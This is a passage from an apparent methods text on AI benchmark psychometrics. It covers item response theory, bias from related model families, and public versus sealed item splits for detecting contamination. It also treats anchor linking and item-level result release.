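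The result is a reason to be cautious about some item-level findings on AI benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues estimated four properties per item from only 12 models. Dhar and colleagues had about 100 models and used variational inference to estimate the Rasch difficulties for their comparison of languages. Their estimates may still be right, but they could probably have checked them with a classical estimator, since no language in their study had more than 400 items.

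Real benchmarks could cause more trouble than the simulated ones. In a simulation based on a standard IRT model, two test takers' responses are independent once their abilities and the item's properties are fixed. Two AI models built on the same base model may share peculiarities that such a simulation leaves out.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) shows how an analyst can check an MCMC fit. It ran four chains for each benchmark, each with 1,000 warm-up steps followed by 1,000 samples. It then checked whether the chains had settled on the same answer, calculated how many independent samples the correlated draws were worth, and counted the steps at which the numerical method broke down. All the benchmarks passed these checks. Before fitting, the study had also ranked the models and items by success rate and measured how well the responses agreed with the order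 that the Rasch model implies.

An estimate from 12 models can pass all these checks and still be very uncertain, because the checks show only that the computation worked. An evaluator can test whether a response matrix is large enough for a DIF analysis by simulating matrices of the same size, with known shifts on a few items, and running the planned analysis on them. The results show how many of the shifts the analysis detects and how many unshifted items it wrongly flags.

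### Why twenty related models are not twenty test takers

Suppose 20 people fine-tune the same base model and submit the results to a leaderboard. If the base model memorized the answer to an item, all 20 models will probably pass it. The leaderboard then shows 20 passes that all come from one event in the base model's training.

The design effect for clustered items also applies to clustered models. Here ρ is the correlation between the results of models in the same family on an item, after accounting for ability and difficulty. The table shows the effect for families of 20 when the two groups in a DIF test consist of different families. The last column gives the share of sound items that a test would flag at the 5% level if it treated every model as independent.

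| Correlation within a family | Design effect | Independent models that 20 are worth | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.9 | 55% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the test would flag about 180 of 400 sound items instead of 20. The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections don't fix this, because they start from p-values that are already too small.

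Much weaker dependence between models can also raise the number of flagged items. In the HarmBench audit, 50 items still crossed the less strict threshold after matching within item types, compared with about 20 expected by chance. If the audit's models fell into closely related groups of five, a correlation of 0.16 within each group would be enough to explain all 50.

How much related models distort the results depends on how the analyst groups them. If the analyst compares older models with newer ones, and every family contributes ten to each group, the advantages shared by a whole family cancel. Advantages that arrived with a family's newest base model do not cancel, because all ten of its newer models inherited them. If the analyst compares Qwen with Llama, the advantages shared within a family are what the comparison is meant to find. Twenty Qwen models can show that Qwen models tend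 to pass an item, but they are poor evidence about open models or Chinese models in general.

Published figures on how similarly models behave can't go into the formula unadjusted. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied nine language models from seven families as judges and found that, because their errors were correlated, they were worth only about two independent votes. That calculation treats all the judges failing the same hard item as dependence, whereas IRT would attribute those failures to the item's difficulty. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, with a correlation of about 0.52, but there even agreement on the right answer raised the correlation. A DIF test depends on the correlation left after accounting for ability and difficulty, which is probably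 lower.

Zheng and Yang's study of near-tied models provides more relevant evidence. They split the accounts into two halves and compared each family's advantages on individual items between the halves. The typical correlation was 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. Models of the same family therefore share strengths and weaknesses on particular items, even when different people fine-tuned them. These correlations are between family averages, so they still don't give the value of ρ for individual models.

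### Splitting, resampling and simulating by family

One remedy is to limit the number of near-copies. Zheng and Yang kept at most five models per family from each account when they estimated DIF, and only one for the rankings. That left 204 to 673 of the thousands of models per benchmark for the rankings. Even those aren't fully independent, since two accounts may have fine-tuned the same base model.

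Splitting by account keeps one person's habits from affecting both halves, but models that share a base can still end up in different halves. To make the halves independent, an analyst would have to put each family entirely in one half, which is impossible when the question is how those families differ. Zheng and Yang also tried leaving out models whose names marked them as merged, distilled or otherwise derived from others, but names are an imperfect guide to ancestry. They acknowledge that their family labels may combine the effects of architecture, training data and uploaders' practices.

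They repeated the whole analysis with nine changes to the population of models. The excess of reversed near-ties on the four benchmarks other than WinoGrande remained after every change, which is good evidence that no single family or prolific account produced it. On WinoGrande, where the main analysis had found no excess, one appeared when they left out the Mistral and Mixtral models. That could be chance, given how many versions of the analysis they ran, or the result for WinoGrande could depend on which models are on the leaderboard.

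Another remedy is to resample whole families of models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a bootstrap that draws whole models instead of individual responses, so that each model's responses stay together. When models are related, the same reasoning requires drawing whole families. The analyst draws families at random with replacement, recalculates the DIF estimate for each resample, and uses the spread of those estimates to measure uncertainty.

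Resampling families with replacement works poorly when there are few of them. Three families can produce only ten different resamples, and some contain the same family three times. The workflow advises treating results from very few independent clusters as describing only the models tested.

A permutation test, which shuffles families between the two groups, has a similar limit. With four families in each group, there are 70 ways to divide them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. A Bonferroni correction for 400 items requires a p-value below 0.000125, which the test can't reach with fewer than nine families in each group. An evaluator with only four can still test a single hypothesis chosen beforehand, such as whether the items from one website became easier than the rest.

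A simulation without DIF can take account of family relations if the analyst builds them in:

1. Estimate the models' abilities and the items' properties, assuming that each item works the same way in both groups.
2. For every family and item, draw a random deviation that all the models in that family share. Use the same spread of deviations in both groups.
3. Generate a response matrix and run the complete DIF analysis on it, including the choice of anchors.
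4. Repeat this a few thousand times and set the threshold from the most extreme DIF statistics, as the HarmBench audit did.

The audit simulated independent models, though, so its threshold was probably too low. If the simulation includes family deviations, an item is flagged only when the two groups differ by more than families ordinarily do. The analyst still has to decide how large the deviations should be, and a handful of families gives only a rough estimate. Running the simulation with several values would show how large the deviations can be before an item is no longer flagged.

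Some questions about gains don't require a population of models. If the question is whether GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 carries over, the two models are fixed, and the uncertainty comes from the items and the variation between runs. The psychology workflow also recommends generalizing over independent items from a defined population when there are too few models. An evaluator can run both models on a fresh random sample of items without estimating any item's difficulty or discrimination.

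### Too few models to test the anchors

Having few test takers also makes it hard to check whether anchors are sound. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) ran into this problem while building a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. It measures quality partly with ten anchor benchmarks, each of which serves as an item. To look for contamination, it planned to compare models released before each benchmark with models released afterwards, since the earlier models couldn't have trained on it.

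Seven of the ten anchors had no earlier models to compare, so the study could test only three. It compared 25 earlier models with 136 later ones on the first, 21 with 28 on the second, and 48 with 182 on the third, a set of mock AIME problems. It flagged all three, but the mock AIME result depended on the analysis. The overall p-value for that set was 0.25 before the study controlled for how scores flatten near the benchmark's maximum, and almost zero afterwards.

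Dividing the models by calendar year instead made nine anchors testable, and six were flagged after the same control. Models in both year groups may have seen a benchmark, so this split is a weaker test for contamination. If the six flags are right, most of the testable anchors have shifted, and methods that find anchors from the data can then fail. Some of the flags may be false if the models are closely related.

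Evaluators also need anchors when a developer replaces a benchmark with a new version. They can link the two versions by running some of the same models on both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined two versions of a test from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The test estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

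Only seven models had results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating the two sets of results had a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling of a model's time horizon on the old version therefore corresponds to an expected 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with an interval of 2.0 to 2.6. Part of an apparent acceleration could come from switching versions.

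The choice of scale can matter as much as the number of models. For six models with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope was 1.31 in percentage points, which suggests larger gains on MMLU-Pro, but 0.98 in logits, which suggests gains of about the same size. The interval in logits runs from 0.79 to 1.16, so the data are too sparse to show that gains carry over in full.

The study estimates that detecting a 10% departure in the link between two versions would take about 23 to 31 shared models, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Related models would raise that number to roughly 50 to 70 if they came in families of five with a correlation of 0.3 between their departures from the line. The study recommends choosing the shared models or items in advance, from different families and across the range of scores. Seven models from one developer would be much worse anchors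 than seven from seven developers.

### Can AI evaluation borrow human test theory?

*Conclusion* is optimistic, reporting that the Rasch and two-parameter models "fit AI benchmark data well". It attributes this to the structure of the data, since people and AI models both pass or fail items of varying difficulty. The same equations can therefore describe both sets of results, even if AI models don't think like people. The measurement roadmap by Truong, Goodman and colleagues cites supporting work on 172 language models and 22 benchmarks, in which an adaptive test estimated a model's accuracy to within 2% using between 1% and 18% of the items.

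Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to carrying tests over from people to machines. Test developers choose and score items according to how a particular human population responds. For an item *i*, Sühr and colleagues write the response as

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i,

where ξ is the trait, α_i is the item's intercept, λ_i is its loading (how strongly it depends on the trait) and ε_i is noise. Scores from two populations are comparable only if the items work the same way in both, a condition called measurement invariance. Evidence of a loading in adults who speak English doesn't establish what the loading is in language models. In the terms used for DIF, a different intercept produces uniform DIF and a different loading produces non-uniform DIF.

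A personality test shows how an average can hide the problem. On a common test scored from 1 to 5, people's average scores on the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. Half the questions are reversed, so agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. A model that answers "strongly agree" to everything gets 5 on half the questions and 1 on the rest, for an average of 3. That score looks like an ordinary person's, although the answers describe someone both outgoing and quiet. Sühr and colleagues report that some of the larger instruction-tuned models appear to answer roughly this way.

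The two positions overlap. The textbook estimates item properties from AI models' own responses, which avoids the objection to using values from human test takers. It also says that how to define constructs for AI is unresolved, and warns that items may work differently across model families. Sühr and colleagues accept that tests designed for AI could build on psychometric methods. Neither position supports treating a model's score on a human intelligence test as a measurement of human-like intelligence.

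They still disagree about how much a good fit shows. With the imaginary coding benchmark copied from a tutorial site, almost every model might have seen the site's popular pages and few the obscure ones. A Rasch model could then fit the results very well, with θ measuring exposure to the site. A good fit shows that one number summarizes the responses, but Sühr and colleagues are right that it doesn't show what the number means.

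An evaluator who uses item difficulties estimated from 2024 models to measure 2026 models assumes that the items work the same way for both groups. A DIF analysis can test that assumption, but when samples are small, finding no DIF is weak evidence that it holds. With 25 independent models in each group, the test would miss a one-logit shift in an item's difficulty more than half the time.

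## Building item pools in which carry-over can be tested

An evaluator who writes a new set of items years after the original has to show that the two sets are equally hard, as the GSM1k paper does at some length. Writing all the items together, then choosing at random which to publish and which to keep sealed, avoids this problem. The published and sealed items then differ only by chance, until a developer trains on the published ones.

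Looking for traces of the items inside a model is a poor substitute. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several contamination detectors on OLMo 2, an open model that had trained on GSM8K's training problems but not its test problems. None could reliably tell the two splits apart. Ordinary differences between the splits could also mislead a detector, whereas random assignment leaves only chance differences.

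### Writing one pool and splitting it

The steps below use arithmetic word problems as an example.

1. State the construct and the claim that the scores should support. Here the construct might be solving word problems of two to six steps, however long the story is.
2. Write a blueprint, a table of how many items of each kind the pool needs. Five numbers of steps and two story lengths make ten cells, and 100 items per cell make a pool of 1,000.
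3. Commission more drafts than the blueprint needs. GSM1k's reviewers passed 65% of the drafts, and at that rate 1,000 items take about 1,530 drafts.
4. Review the drafts, try them on a few models, and remove the faulty ones.
5. Within each cell, assign half of the items at random to a public set and half to a sealed set.
6. Run the old and new models several times on both sets with the same settings, and record the result of every run on every item.

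Evaluators should finish removing items before the random assignment. Once half of the items are public, users will report errors in that half only, and an evaluator who fixes just those errors makes the two halves different.

Step 4 has a long history in educational testing. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how test developers try out items on a representative sample before the items count towards anyone's score. With AI models, if an evaluator keeps the items that one model happened to fail, regression to the mean can produce a false gain on those items. If the evaluator selects the items before splitting them, this false gain should be about equal in both halves and cancel when the evaluator compares them.

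Items from the same template should go into the same half, because training on one may help with the others. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, puts at most one item from each group of related questions into its sealed set. That set has 500 items, with 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law. The benchmark also has a published set and a reserve of 672 items that will replace the sealed set if it leaks.

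Good items take a long time to write and check. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems that each took experts about 11 hours, or roughly 9,000 hours in total. At that rate, a pool of 1,000 items would take about 11,000 hours.

### Comparing the two gains

The test statistic is the gain on public items minus the gain on sealed ones:

D = (new − old on public items) − (new − old on sealed items).

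D should be close to zero if an update helps equally with both halves, and positive if the new model trained on the public items. In the second case, the sealed gain is the better estimate of how much the model improved on items of this kind. The comparison works best when the old model's training ended before the public items came out, because if both models trained on those items, most of the inflation appears in both scores and cancels out.

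Comparing one model's scores on the two parts is less informative, because the parts may differ in difficulty. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 held-out ones. The 28 models tested scored 3.8 points lower on the public items on average, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.3 points. But that interval reflects only variation between models. If the items' pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.3, chance variation in which 30 items are public adds a standard error of about 6 points, so the public items may be harder just by chance.

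In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) randomly split 1,000 tool-use tasks into public and private halves and tested 20 models on both. Most models scored higher on the public half, by as much as 9.6 points. The gaps averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's. Bandi and colleagues treat these gaps as a reason to investigate rather than proof of contamination. For a model that passes 65% of the tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 3 points, and a public half that happened to be easier would raise every model's gap.

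The same figures provide a direct test of carry-over, with fairly encouraging results. D for two models is the difference between their public-private gaps. The gaps for OpenAI's models all lay between 7.0 and 9.6 points, so D for any two of them is at most 2.6 points in either direction. GPT-5.4 passed 70.6% of all the tasks, 20.5 points more than GPT-5.1's 50.1%. Since D is at most 2.6 points, the gain on the private half was at least 19 points, so nearly all of the improvement extended to tasks outside the public set.

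### How large a difference the test can detect

If the item-level gains have a standard deviation of *s* and each set has *n* independent items, the standard error of D is

s × √(2/n).

With one run per model, an item's gain is +1, 0 or −1. If an update turns 15% of items from failures into passes and 10% from passes into failures, the item gains have a standard deviation of about 0.5. With 500 items in each set, the standard error of D is 0.5 × √(2/500) = 0.032, or 3.2 points. Only differences above about 6 points are statistically significant, and a true difference of that size would reach significance half the time.

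Repeated runs help because much of the variation in single-run gains comes from luck. In the table, the single-run variance is 0.25, of which 0.20 comes from luck and 0.05 from real differences between items. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Runs per model on each item | Standard deviation of item gains | Standard error of D | Smallest significant D | D detected 80% of the time |
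|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.22 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The first few repeated runs improve precision a great deal, but after that only adding items improves it much. Detecting a difference of 3 points 80% of the time would take about 4,400 items per set with one run and 1,600 with five. If the items come in related clusters, these numbers would have to be multiplied by the design effect.

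For example, if the new model had memorized a fifth of the public items and passed those 95% of the time instead of 60%, its public gain would be 7 points too large. With 500 items per set, the test would detect this about 60% of the time with one run and about 95% of the time with five.

An uneven split also reduces precision. GIM has 615 public problems and 205 private ones. With a standard deviation of 0.5, D would have a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with 3.5 for an even split of the same pool. For AusClinBench's 30 and 112 items, the standard error would be 10 points, so the test could detect only a very large difference.

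GIM also shows how easily an evaluator can set the threshold too low. Patel and colleagues kept all 820 problems private until they had tested their models, so none of those models can have trained on them. They estimated each model's ability separately on the two sets. The median gap was 0.13 logits, and 5% of the gaps were larger than about 0.45. They plan to review any model whose gap is more than twice its standard error. Judging from their published intervals for the whole pool, that threshold would be only about 0.12 logits, so it would flag more than half of these clean models.

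One likely reason is that their formula counts five judges' scores of the same answer as separate evidence, which makes the standard errors too small. The gaps among clean models give a more realistic threshold. With a threshold of 0.45 logits, an evaluator would wrongly flag only about one clean model in 20.

### What equal gains would leave open

When a test is small, D may be close to zero by chance. If D is 1 point with a standard error of 3.2, the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +7 points, which is compatible with full carry-over but also with a public gain that is 7 points too large. The evaluator should therefore report the interval and not just the absence of a significant difference.

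Even a more precise result has limits, because random assignment gives both halves the pool's peculiarities. If the same small team wrote every item, its members may favour round numbers, put the important fact in the last sentence, or rarely include irrelevant details. If the updated model has learned these habits, its scores will rise on both the public and sealed sets. Another team could write a third set from the same blueprint without seeing the first team's items. A smaller gain on that set would suggest that the model had learned the first team's style, although the evaluator would again have to check that the new items were comparable.

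Items can also share a source. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a private test of clinical genomics built from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall the answers without having seen the questions. The paper also notes that a new item may follow a pattern so common in training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning. In both cases, the public and sealed gains could be equal and still be weak evidence of improvement on the construct.

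The sealed items may also leak. When an evaluator tests a closed model, each run sends the questions to the developer's servers. *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarks, warned that researchers could leak test items to developers in this way. If the developer then trained an update on both halves, D would again be close to zero. Patel and colleagues used only services whose terms forbid training on their data, which reduces the risk but depends on the companies following those terms.

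A clearly positive D doesn't prove that the model trained on public items either, since repeated tuning to the public score can also produce one. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes this happening to an entry in an image-analysis competition. Large improvements on the public leaderboard held up on the private data, but small ones did not. The paper estimates that a public change of 0.003 had only a 60% to 70% chance of being in the right direction.

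### Freezing a recipe and drawing new tasks

When suitable material keeps arriving, an evaluator can fix the procedure for making items and use it to produce new ones after training. *Benchmark Factory* did this with code changes at Meta. An AI agent looked for changes that would make good tasks, ran several Claude models on them, and revised the selection until the stronger models led the weaker ones by at least 5 points. The agent could also adjust the prompt and the pass mark, and a separate language model graded the code.

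This procedure could easily produce a benchmark that suits only the models used to build it. In one of the five benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first passed 70% and 68% of the tasks. After the agent switched to larger code changes, they passed 67% and 59%. To see how often luck alone would meet the requirements, the team shuffled the results so that no model was really better. In simulations, five fresh draws of tasks produced an acceptable benchmark at most 1.4% of the time, but the simulations did not include the agent's repairs.

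For a stronger check, the team froze the search, prompt, grader and pass mark, then drew new tasks and tested differences that had played no part in the construction. GPT-5.5 still led GPT-5.4, as described earlier. On 551 tasks, Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort, a difference of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.2 to 10.2). GPT-5.5 was also the grader and might have favoured its own answers, but that can't explain a difference between two settings of a Claude model.

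Opus 4.6 led Opus 4.5 by 24 points on the 96 tasks used to build one benchmark, but by only about 2 points when the team ran both models on 52 newly drawn tasks in October 2026. The tuning may have exaggerated the original lead, but the lead was 33 points on 24 tasks that the agent had not been allowed to use for tuning. The team had also changed the harness, the software that runs the coding agent, before the October test. This change may have helped the older model more, which is a good reason to rerun old models whenever the settings change.

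### Keeping one scale as items change

Sealed items eventually leak or become too easy, and scores on their replacements may not be comparable with earlier scores. Linking puts the old and new items on the same ability scale, usually through anchor items that appear in both versions.

Fixed-parameter calibration is one way to do this. The evaluator estimates the anchors' difficulty and discrimination, then keeps those values fixed and gives reference models the anchors and the new items together. The evaluator estimates each model's ability from its results on the anchors, then uses the models' results on the new items to estimate those items' difficulty and discrimination. Under the Rasch model, for example, if models with ability 1 pass a new item half the time, its difficulty is 1. Evaluators can then test future models on the new items without retesting the old models.

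Habba, Itzhak and colleagues tried this in *Growing Pains* (April 2026), using a statistical model that allows several abilities. They added datasets one at a time to two collections, one with results from 395 AI models and the other from 428. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted an AI model's full score to within 2 to 3 points on average. Re-estimating every parameter at each step was no more accurate, and it shifts the scale so that older ability estimates are no longer comparable.

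Averaging scores on a random sample of 100 items ranked models nearly as well as fixed-parameter calibration on one collection, with a correlation of 0.91 against 0.94, and equally well on the other. Calibration had a larger advantage when there were fewer anchors. It also needed many test takers, and on the first collection its results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at around 100.

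These results don't show that the scale would stay fixed across generations of models. Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order, so the later steps did not consistently involve newer models. In real use, anchors may leak. If they become 0.3 logits easier for the newer reference models without any change in the models' ability, the fixed difficulties make these models look 0.3 logits better than they are. The new items then look 0.3 logits harder than they are, and any later model that takes only those items will also look 0.3 logits too able. This error remains even after the evaluator has retired every leaked anchor.

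The evaluator should therefore keep anchors sealed and check them for drift at each link, since a shift can be a sign of a leak, as Jiang and colleagues note. Purification can set aside a few bad anchors but can't detect a shift that all the anchors share.

Evaluators can also link item sets by testing the same models on each set. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* divided large benchmarks into parts of at least 100 items and used the same group of models to calibrate every part. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) extends a scale when a model becomes too strong for the existing items. It searches for new items that the model passes about half the time, then uses a panel of reference models to place them on the old scale.

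In December 2025, the research organization Epoch AI linked whole benchmarks in this way, with colleagues at Google DeepMind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 average scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. It models a score as

σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the AI model's capability, D here is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models connect their benchmarks. This is very useful for studying progress over many years, since most benchmarks are too easy or too hard for most models.

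But the method can't check whether individual items work the same way for old and new models. If a tenth of a benchmark leaked and raised the newer models' scores by 4 points, the data would show only the higher scores, which could appear in the fit as higher capability or a steeper α. The paper acknowledges that working with averages leaves some invariance properties unverified. For example, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Epoch AI's scale can therefore show a long trend but can't separate the general part of a gain from the item-specific part.

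### Releasing results while keeping items secret

Outsiders can check for item-specific gains only if they can see how each model did on each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish this information by default, along with the items, the models' responses and the test settings. Its repository, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record keeps the original item separate from the prompt the model received, so a researcher can tell whether two models were tested under the same conditions.

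The paper uses 1,000 items from bAbI, an older set of reasoning tasks, to show what averages can hide. The items were meant to test deduction, with questions such as which animal a wolf named Emily is afraid of. Based on the results, the items formed three clusters that closely matched their correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name. An update that changed this tendency could raise scores without improving deduction.

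One objection to publishing items is that it makes contamination more likely. The paper replies that developers can filter known items out of their training data, and that outsiders can use the published responses to check developers' claims. These measures help when developers are careful, but filters can miss paraphrases, and a developer who wants a higher score can choose not to filter. The risk is acceptable for the public half of a randomly split pool because evaluators can use the sealed half to detect the effect of contamination, which they couldn't do if every item were published.

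The paper proposes three compromises: withholding some items, giving access only to registered researchers who accept conditions of use, and releasing items after a fixed delay. An evaluator could also publish the sealed set's response matrix with a code and a blueprint cell for each item, but not the item text. Outsiders could then calculate D or run a DIF analysis, but they could not find out why an item was flagged.

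Someone still has to check the quality of the hidden items. *TRUCE* suggests that an independent auditor could do this. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, gives each item a short code computed from its text, which can reveal later changes to the item. It also describes how a third party can audit its private set without seeing it. Such an audit can confirm that the evaluator followed the stated procedure, but spotting an ambiguous question normally requires reading it. *Benchmark Factory* can't release any of its tasks because they contain Meta's internal code, so outsiders have to rely on the published description and the company's own reviewers.

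Delayed release works well when the evaluator keeps further sealed sets in reserve. After each round, the evaluator publishes the sealed items so that outsiders can check the earlier results. The next round uses a new sealed set from the same random split. More rounds leave fewer items for each. A pool of 1,000 could provide one public and three sealed sets of 250 items instead of two sets of 500. With five runs per item, this would raise the standard error of D from 1.9 to 2.7 points.
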